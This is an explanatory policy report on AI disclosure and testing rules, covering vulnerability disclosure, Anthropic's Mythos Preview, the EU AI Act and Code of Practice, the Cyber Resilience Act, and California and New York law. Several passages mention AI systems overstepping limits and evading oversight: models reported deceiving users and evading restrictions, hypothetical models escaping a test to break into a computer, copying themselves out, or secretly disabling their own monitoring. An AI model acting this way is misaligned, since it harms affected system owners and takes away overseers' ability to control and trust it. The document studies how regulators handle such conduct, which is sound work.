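# Rules for disclosure and public testing of high-risk AI models: what a regulatory framework would need to contain

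## The three kinds of rule and why they are proposed

Some AI models can now find security flaws in ordinary software, and write code to exploit them, faster than people can fix them. Since the spring of 2026, legislators, researchers and some of the companies involved have been asking what developers (the organisations that train these models) should have to disclose, to whom, and when. Their proposals fall into three kinds. Reporting duties require developers to disclose what their models find, do or can do. Public testing protocols require them to publish how they measured a dangerous capability, in enough detail for others to repeat the measurement. Risk tiers sort models by capability or risk and attach duties to each level, so that the developer of a small model for translating menus has few or no duties.

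Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security, where people were arguing about disclosure well before AI entered into it.

### Vulnerabilities and coordinated disclosure

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to break its security. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) defines the damage as harm to "confidentiality, integrity, or availability", which means an attacker could read data, alter it, or stop the system from working. A bug that occasionally crashes a program counts as a vulnerability if anyone on the internet can trigger the crash at will. An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses a vulnerability to do something the software's maker did not permit.

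Writers use "zero-day" in two senses. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an announcement by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, uses it for any flaw that the software's makers did not know about. Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses it only for flaws that attackers were already exploiting on the day they became public. A duty to report "zero-days" would cover thousands of flaws in the first sense but only a small fraction of them in the second. The wider sense, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, suits a reporting rule better.

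A CVE record is an entry in the international public list of known vulnerabilities. Each record has a standard identifier, so everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Authorised organisations issue the identifiers, and the issuer is often the company that made the software. Taking part is voluntary, and the CVE Program does not allow issuers to assign an identifier to a flaw that nobody expects to make public, so the list never includes every flaw that finders know about.

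An invented case shows how these pieces fit together. Larder is free code that thousands of phone apps use to open compressed photographs. Its maintainers, the people responsible for fixing it, are two volunteers. Ana, a security researcher with no connection to the project, notices that Larder never checks whether the size recorded in a photograph's file is correct. A file with a false size makes Larder write past the end of its allotted memory, and a skilled attacker could use this to take over the phone of anyone who opens the picture.

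Ana could post this online, and every attacker would learn of it along with the volunteers. Coordinated disclosure means telling the maintainer first and the public later, after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into phases, and Ana's case runs through them like this:

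1. **Discovery.** Ana finds the flaw and makes a sample photograph that crashes Larder. Security people call such a demonstration a proof of concept.
2. **Reporting.** She sends it privately to the volunteers and says that she will publish in 90 days. Until then everyone keeps quiet, an arrangement known as an embargo. If the volunteers never answer, she can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which helps to reach maintainers and to manage cases that involve several of them.
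3. **Validation and prioritisation.** The volunteers reproduce the crash and decide that it matters more than the feature they were building.
4. **Remediation.** They write a patch, and Ana confirms that it works.
5. **Public awareness.** On day 40 they release the new version with a short advisory and a CVE record.
6. **Deployment.** App makers rebuild their apps with the new Larder, and phone owners install the updates.

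The last phase is more dangerous than it looks, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the patched code. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes the "patch gap", the time during which a fix exists but many machines still lack it. (An "N-day" is a publicly known flaw that has been patched on only some machines.) Attackers used to need weeks to exploit the gap. The WannaCry attack of 2017, for example, came 59 days after the relevant patch. A current model can sometimes produce a working exploit from a patch within hours.

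CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, warns that a long embargo on disclosing a flaw does not necessarily make anyone safer. Somebody else may find the same flaw, and each extra person who knows about it could leak it. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* acknowledges that security professionals still disagree about the right way to disclose.

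### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. In the preceding weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not train the model specifically for hacking. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so a rule confined to models built for hacking would have missed it. The same improvements also made the model better at patching flaws, and a ban on the skill would have taken it away from defenders too.

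Anthropic responded to the second problem with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. The twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access too. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, in over 15 countries. Mosk points out that the project left out Chinese and Russian firms, which Anthropic's terms already excluded, and the independent researchers who earn bounties by finding flaws in other companies' code.

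Glasswing partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had loosened this rule, so that partners could share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. In October the company opened three tiers of access to security professionals who apply and qualify, and began moving Glasswing members into one of them.

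Anthropic made all of these choices itself. Its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, gives the model's hacking skills as the main reason for withholding it. A footnote adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own voluntary rulebook for dangerous capabilities, did not require the decision. American law apparently did not require it either. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, from the law firm CMS, concludes that in the United States the choice to release is broadly up to the companies.

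Holding Mythos back may have been a smaller sacrifice than the headlines implied, because an Anthropic official noted in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the company had never formally planned a general release of this version. Sceptics also suspected a publicity stunt. That suspicion is hard to fully sustain, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests and confirmed that the model could attack poorly defended networks autonomously.

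The argument for binding rules is mostly that the next developer may be less careful. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, observed that OpenAI had announced a similarly capable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, within two weeks and on far looser terms. He wants the EU to require authorisation before the most capable general-purpose models reach the market. Supporters of voluntary arrangements can reply that Glasswing seems to have worked. Mosk found that firms with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to excluded firms, with no sign that attackers exploited the additional flaws. This supports staged access, but it is weaker evidence against binding rules because it concerns one release by one developer that chose to be careful.

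A separate argument concerns the volume of flaws. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of those its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 to maintainers and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. This ratio is rough, because patches take time, so recent reports lower it, and because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check and may include false alarms. Still, flaws are clearly being found faster than they are fixed, and Anthropic has confirmed others that it has not yet had the capacity to report. In an abstract reproduced in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026), Melissa Hathaway argues that disclosure must now become a coordinated national and international effort.

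### Four meanings of "disclosure"

People in this debate use "disclosure" to mean at least four things. If a draft rule does not distinguish between them, information will go to the wrong people or at the wrong time.

**A flaw that an AI finds in other people's software.** This is the Larder case with a model in Ana's place, and the maintainer should hear about the flaw before the public does. Developers already have policies for this, such as OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Ana sends one report, but a model can generate hundreds for the same two volunteers, so Anthropic promises to try to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings.

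A flaw can also be in the AI itself, such as a form of words that makes a chatbot ignore its safety rules. The developer must fix it, but the person who finds it is often an outside researcher. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers reports of vulnerabilities in the company's own systems. Older systems for reporting vulnerabilities fit this kind of flaw less well. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice has not obviously lost confidentiality, integrity or availability, so it may not count as a vulnerability for CVE purposes.

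*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" as a broad term for a condition or behaviour that lets someone violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. It compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous, and the forms range from 7 fields to 53. The same trick may work on models from several companies, and whoever finds it usually has to report it to each company separately.

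One kind of rule covers **incidents that an AI has already caused**, such as breaking into a computer or deleting a customer's records. Victims and regulators need to know quickly, and waiting for a patch may make matters worse. In *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) reported that researchers had documented models trying to deceive users, evade restrictions and get into other computer systems. They found no broad legal requirement in the United States for developers to tell the public about such behaviour.

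**A dangerous capability that the AI has** may need to be reported even if nothing is broken and no incident has happened. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a bill that would make developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, report dangerous capabilities. Anthropic put an early version of Mythos Preview into internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, and a duty that began only at public release would not have covered those six weeks.

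The idea of treating model risks like software flaws is older than Mythos. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed that developers warn one another about significant risks in their models and share the remedies, as in coordinated disclosure. The analogy is limited because a patch removes a vulnerability, while safeguards can restrict a capability without removing it from the model. The release of a patch is an obvious time to publish a software flaw, but a rule for models has to set the time of publication some other way.

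One event can call for all four. Suppose a model under test uses the Larder flaw to break into a computer outside the test, despite instructions to stay inside it. The volunteers need the details of the flaw. The developer needs to find out why its model disobeyed. The regulator and the computer's owner need to know about the break-in, and whoever decides which safeguards the model requires needs to know that it can do this. It would be safe to tell the public about the break-in the next day, but not to explain how the model did it until the volunteers have released a patch.

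### Why the rules depend on one another

Placing a model in a risk tier requires measuring it. If every developer designs its own test, two companies can place equally capable models in different tiers, even if both act in good faith. This is the main argument for public testing protocols. Protocols also need tiers, because without them a test score doesn't oblige anyone to act.

Reporting duties depend on tiers to settle which developers must report, and on tests to give "dangerous capability" a meaning that a court could apply. Reports can also reveal gaps in the tests. If a model scores low on a hacking test and then breaks into a server, the people who run the test may never learn that it missed something unless the incident is reported. Some legislators also want the government to be able to stop a model's release, a power included in the Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would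 let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). An official with that power would need a test result and a threshold to compare it with.

The work falls to several actors, and the Mythos episode already had most of them.

| Actor | What it does | In the Mythos episode |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the AI model | Anthropic |
| Maintainer | Fixes a piece of software | The OpenBSD project, among hundreds of others |
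| Coordinator | Helps finders and maintainers to handle a report | Bodies such as CERT/CC, when a maintainer does not respond |
| Evaluator | Tests what the model can do | The UK AI Security Institute, and Anthropic's own staff |
| Regulator | Enforces legal duties | The European Commission's AI Office, for models on the EU market |
| Outside researcher | Looks for flaws independently of the maker | Bounty hunters, without access to the model |

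These roles overlap. In April Anthropic was the developer, the finder of the flaws and one of the evaluators, and it chose who got access. Elsewhere, testing and enforcement were separated, though they belong together. The British institute published its test results within six days but, as Farrell notes, the UK's approach relies on the goodwill of developers. The EU had a law and an office to enforce it, but CMS reported that it was unclear whether that office had been able to examine the model.

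## What EU law already requires

Two EU laws already impose reporting duties like those legislators now want for AI. The duties in the AI Act apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, while those in the Cyber Resilience Act apply to makers of software and connected devices. The AI Act duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

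The AI Act classifies systems as "high-risk" by their use, so software that sorts job applications can be high-risk even if the model inside it is modest. In ordinary debate, a high-risk model is a very capable one, such as Mythos Preview, but the Act's term for the most capable models is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A draft that confuses the two terms will regulate the wrong products.

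A hypothetical developer, Halden, illustrates how the duties apply. Halden is training a general-purpose model that is good at writing code and plans to sell access to the model in Europe.

### Notifying the Commission

Halden's first duty is to notify the European Commission, and it applies before Halden has a product. A model falls into the systemic-risk category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once training compute passes 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks. According to the Commission's *Article 52*, the text of that provision with the 2026 amendments, the two weeks run from the day the model meets the condition or the day "it becomes known that it will be met". Companies plan their computing months ahead, so if Halden approves a training run in March that will cross the line in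 June, the notification is due in March or early April.

Halden can attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds them insufficient, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified it about, or act on an alert from its panel of independent scientists. After such a designation, the developer must wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the systemic-risk duties apply to open-source models too.

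After notifying the Commission, Halden can continue training without waiting for an answer, and no provision here requires the Commission to approve the model before release. Farrell's proposal for prior authorisation would fill this gap. The public learns little at this stage. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, but it doesn't have to say what any of them can do.

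### Four continuing duties

Once a model is in the category, Article 55 applies. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, from a nonprofit that hosts a copy of the Act, gives four duties:

- **Evaluation.** Halden must test the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm.
- **Risk mitigation.** It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that come from developing the model as well as from selling it.
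- **Incident reporting.** It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay".
- **Security.** It must protect the model, and the physical infrastructure that holds it, against attack.

Article 55's obligations are binding, but they do not specify a testing protocol, the level of capability at which a safeguard becomes necessary, or the number of days allowed for reporting an incident. The article also applies the Act's confidentiality rules to any information the AI Office obtains, so reporting to the regulator does not make that information public.

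### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the missing detail is in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted. The European Commission's page for the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, dates it to 10 July 2025. The code has three chapters, and only the Safety and Security chapter concerns models with systemic risk.

Halden must first write a framework setting out how it will judge and control the risks of its models. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. After release, it must review the framework at least once a year.

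The core of the framework is a set of risk tiers. Halden must define them by what the model can do, be able to measure whether the model has reached each one, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. Halden also describes the safeguards it would need for each tier. It estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached, which gives the AI Office some warning.

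The Code requires tiers for four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The entry on cyberattacks explicitly includes automated discovery of vulnerabilities, the capability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

Halden writes its own tiers, though. It could set the top one at "finds flaws in small programs" while a competitor set its own at "takes over a well-defended company network", and both could meet the three conditions. The Code limits this freedom somewhat by requiring each developer to justify its tiers, keep its framework at the state of the art, and leave a safety margin in case its tests missed part of the model's ability. These requirements let the AI Office object to a careless framework, but they don't provide a common scale for comparing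 frameworks.

Halden itself judges whether the risks are acceptable. If it finds that they are not, it must not go ahead until it has dealt with them, which could mean delaying the release, restricting who gets access or withdrawing a model already on sale. It must run a full assessment before release, and lighter tests throughout the model's life at points it chooses in advance, such as when training compute reaches a given amount.

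Halden must then get a **model report** to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. It must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. For each relevant evaluation, it gives the results, how it ran and scored the evaluation, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. A separate appendix to the Code covers the quality of the testing. Halden also attaches any available reports from outside evaluators and describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

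Halden can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and Halden promptly sends its reasons for going ahead. After that, Halden must update the report whenever something seriously undermines those reasons, and generally every six months for its most capable models. Because the deadline depends on release, it does not cover a period of internal use like the one before the Mythos Preview announcement.

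The Code's wording on **security and outside research** is firmer than the Act's. Halden must name the attackers it is defending against, including at least criminal or other non-state groups. The Code describes such a group as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The requirement does not apply if anyone can already download a more capable model, since there would be little point in guarding the weaker one.

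Halden must also give independent evaluators free access to the released model and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless it can show that the model is no riskier than one already assessed. It may not retaliate against these evaluators if they follow basic rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These protections for good-faith research amount to a small safe harbour, but they cover only the evaluators Halden admits, not somebody like Ana, who tests the product uninvited.

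Publication is the weakest part. Halden must publish summaries of its framework and model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken its safeguards, and it need not publish a summary for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed. The published summary describes test results only at a high level. The AI Office might read that Halden's model wrote working exploits for a particular share of the flaws in a test, with samples of how it did so. The public might read only that the model has significant cyber capabilities and that Halden restricts access to them, which is too little information for outsiders to repeat the measurement.

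### What signing proves

A company that signs the Code promises to follow it, but the signature is not evidence that the company has done so. Even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of legal compliance, according to the Code's own statement of objectives. The European Commission has nevertheless judged the Code adequate for demonstrating compliance, and it offers companies that follow the Code less paperwork and more legal certainty. A future European harmonised standard would benefit them more, because under Article 55 compliance with such a standard creates a presumption that the developer has met the duties it covers.

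In April 2026 the Commission listed 28 signatories to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers were not on the list. A company that does not sign must still meet every obligation in Articles 52 and 55 if its model has systemic risk, and must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means".

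The difference matters most where the Code sets a specific number. If a non-signatory reports a death on the twelfth day, it has missed the Code's ten-day limit but never agreed to it. The AI Office would have to argue that twelve days was "undue delay". It could cite the Code as a sign of what the industry considers feasible, and it might well win. Still, a drafter who wants a firm deadline should put it in the law.

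### The incident timetable

The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025) lists four kinds of harm: death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The scope of this definition is disputed. The Code's timetable adds a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which include a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

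A signatory's first report is due within:

- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- **10 days** for a death;
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties.

Suppose Halden learns on 1 October that an attacker used its model in a serious breach of a water company's office network. The first report is due by 6 October. It covers the basic facts, including who suffered harm, what led to it, what Halden is doing about it and what it recommends the authorities do. If Halden files on the last day and the incident remains open, it must send an update by 3 November, four weeks later. If Halden resolves the matter on 10 November, the final report is due within 60 days, by 9 January, and must include an analysis of the root cause. If the attack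 had also done serious and irreversible damage to the pumping stations, the first report would have been due by 3 October.

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough. This could reward a company for not looking, so the Code also requires signatories to search for incidents in sources such as police reports, news coverage and incident databases. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). Fear of liability can also discourage reporting, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's assurance that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

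There is no separate reporting deadline for near misses, which are events that could have become serious incidents but did not. A near miss may require Halden to review its framework or update its model report. If a pattern of near misses seems connected to a serious incident, Halden's report on that incident should include the pattern. Halden does not have to disclose an isolated near miss that leaves its risk assessment unchanged.

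### High-risk systems and the dates that moved

Article 73 sets a separate duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems, the Act's other category. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives a general reporting deadline of 15 days, shortened to 10 for a death and 2 for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights under EU law. Reports go to the market surveillance authority (the national product regulator) in the country where the incident happened.

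The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force and postponed the main requirements. The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

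It is not entirely clear whether Article 73 was postponed with them. The amendment postpones three sections of Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment does not change its date, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply it is hard to identify a system the duty would cover. The European Commission describes the rules on high-risk systems as postponed and does not mention Article 73 separately. The duty will probably start in practice in December 2027 for most systems, but a cautious company would not rely on that date if its system were involved in a death.

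The amendment also changed who receives some of these reports. If Halden builds a recruitment tool on its own model, it will generally report serious incidents with the tool to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) includes a draft of the reporting form for high-risk systems. The postponement did not affect Articles 52 and 55, so developers of the most capable models got no extra time.

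### The Cyber Resilience Act

The AI Act's reporting duty applies to harm that an AI has caused, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act concerns flaws in products, which makes it closer to the Larder case. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 and fall on manufacturers, companies that sell software or connected hardware under their own name. The Act covers a coding program that Halden sells for customers to install, but usually not a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers and that people only visit.

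Under the central duty, a manufacturer must report any "actively exploited vulnerability" in its product once it becomes aware of it (Springlex, *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, 2024). *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024), an academic analysis from just after the law's adoption, identifies this category as a notable addition to existing practice. A flaw qualifies only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. Manufacturers do not have to report an unexploited flaw, however serious, but may do so voluntarily.

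The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires a manufacturer to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a vulnerability in its product is being actively exploited. The warning need only identify the vulnerability and the countries where the product is available. Within 72 hours, the manufacturer must send a fuller notification that includes the measures it has taken or plans to take. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For severe security incidents that affect a product, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

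ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes the one website that handles all of these reports. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, normally receives each report at the same time as the computer emergency team in the manufacturer's home country. That team forwards the report to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, but in exceptional circumstances it can delay this on security grounds. This power makes sense because a report may describe an unfixed flaw that attackers are using. The manufacturer must tell affected users what they need to know, but it doesn't have to tell the public.

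The duties cover products sold before the law existed, and they continue after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The firm also warns that one event can trigger several reporting deadlines. If the water company's attacker took personal data, for instance, data-protection law would require a separate report to a different authority within 72 hours.

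### Why an unexploited flaw falls outside both laws

Suppose Halden's model, rather than Ana, finds the flaw in Larder's photo-opening code during a test on an isolated computer in October 2026. The model writes a working exploit. Nobody outside Halden knows, and nobody has been harmed.

Under the AI Act, Halden has no serious incident to report because no harm has occurred. Halden must test the model for cyber capabilities and include the relevant results in its model report, so the AI Office may learn that the model can find flaws of this type. But nothing in Article 55 or the Code requires Halden to name Larder in that report or to tell the two volunteers who maintain Larder's code.

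The Cyber Resilience Act does not help the volunteers either. Halden does not make Larder, and its test is not an attack by a malicious actor. The volunteers are not manufacturers, because they give their code away outside any business. The companies whose apps contain Larder are manufacturers, but they do not know about the flaw, and even if Halden told them, they would have no exploitation to report. Under these two laws, Halden can decide when to warn the volunteers, or whether to warn them at all. Anthropic's thousands of reports to open-source maintainers were voluntary in the same sense.

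Small changes to the facts would create a duty to report. If criminals find and exploit the flaw, an app maker that learns of attacks through its own app has 24 hours to send an early warning. If Halden's model gets out of the test and breaks into another company's server, that may be a serious cybersecurity breach, which Halden would have five days to report under the Code. In both cases, the report comes after the attack that an earlier warning to the volunteers might have prevented.

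Another provision, in the Cyber Resilience Act, comes closer. It is reproduced in *CHAPTER II*, published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, and requires manufacturers that find a vulnerability in a component of their product, including an open-source component, to report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. The duty begins on 11 December 2027 and applies whether or not anyone has exploited the vulnerability. If Halden's coding program contains Larder, Halden will then have to tell the volunteers what its model found. If the program uses other code to open photographs, Halden won't have to tell them, although the flaw and the danger to phone owners are identical. This is probably the most useful text in either law for a drafter, because it already sends the right information to the right people, but it would need to be extended to finders who do not use the component themselves.

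The table shows who must tell whom. Entries marked "Code" bind only companies that have signed the Code, and those marked "CRA" come from the Cyber Resilience Act.

| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify a model with systemic risk (AI Act, Article 52) | The model meets the condition, or the developer knows that it will | European Commission | 2 weeks | An entry on a list of models |
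| Evaluate the model, reduce its risks and secure it (AI Act, Article 55) | The model has systemic risk | No separate report; under the Code, results go into the model report | Continuous | Nothing directly |
| Submit a safety framework (Code) | Notification and planned release | AI Office | Final within 4 weeks of notification and 2 weeks before release; copy within 5 business days | A summary, if necessary for managing risk |
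| Submit a model report (Code) | Release | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | A summary, on the same condition |
| Report a serious incident with the model (AI Act, Article 55; days from the Code) | Harm or a serious breach in which the model played a part | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days; updates every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Nothing required |
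| Report a serious incident with a high-risk system (AI Act, Article 73) | Harm linked to the system | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 2, 10 or 15 days; probably no practical effect before December 2027 | Nothing required |
| Report an actively exploited vulnerability (CRA) | Reliable evidence of an attack through the maker's own product | National emergency team and ENISA | 24 hours; 72 hours; 14 days after a fix | Affected users hear, but not the general public |
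| Report a severe security incident (CRA) | An incident that affects the security of the maker's own product | National emergency team and ENISA | 24 hours; 72 hours; one month after that | Affected users hear, but not the general public |
| Report a flaw in a component (CRA, from 11 December 2027) | A manufacturer finds a flaw in a component of its own product | The component's maker or maintainer | No fixed number of days | Nothing required |
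| Report an unexploited flaw that an AI finds in unrelated software | No duty | Nobody | None | Nothing required |

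## What US law already requires

No US federal law imposes duties like those in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. The binding rules come from three states. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. President Trump has ordered a voluntary review of new models and signed a voluntary accord with six companies. Some members of Congress want a federal law that would override the state laws.

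### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). That threshold is ten times the figure in the EU's presumption. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Suppose that Halden, the hypothetical developer from the EU cases, meets both conditions.

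Much of the law depends on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition might therefore exclude a cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs the model, however much damage the attack does.

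Halden must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which it would consider a capability dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its models inside the company. It must review the framework every year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

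Halden must also follow the framework, so its own promises become legal duties. The promises can be modest, though, because the law doesn't set thresholds or prescribe safeguards, and arranging thresholds in tiers is optional. If a commitment becomes inconvenient, Halden can weaken it and publish a justification. A cautious legal department might well conclude that a vague framework is safer than a precise one.

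Halden must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. Every frontier developer has to give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Halden doesn't have to publish the prompts, tools or number of attempts behind a result, so outsiders could not repeat its tests.

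Halden may redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Other information goes only to the state. Frontier developers of any size have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

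- unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or theft or alteration of them, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of the model that causes death or injury;
- deception by the model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

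All but the last of these require harm. The list is much narrower than the EU's. Halden would have to report the breach of the water company's office network under the EU's Code of Practice, but probably not in California if nobody was hurt and the damage was less than $1 billion.

Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. If a developer used a model internally for six weeks before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the whole period could fall between two summaries.

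These reports and summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. The state may therefore learn that a particular company's model behaved dangerously without the public ever finding out.

Employees who assess or manage these risks may report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the state Attorney General, federal authorities or their own managers, and the developer may not retaliate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

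Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. These penalties apply only to large developers, for which $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but doesn't risk this fine.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and replaced the text before it took effect. The new version copies California's definitions of frontier developers, catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official code (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

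The act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers. A bank that runs its customer service on Halden's model would therefore have no obligations under the act.

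New York's publication duties and permitted redactions match California's, except for a small difference in wording. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. New York's wording might help a regulator challenge a framework that is too general.

The reporting rules differ more. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Suppose Halden's engineers discover at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 that a model doing ordinary coding work has been secretly disabling its own monitoring, and that this demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Halden must report to New York by noon on Thursday 4 March and to California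 by 16 March. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

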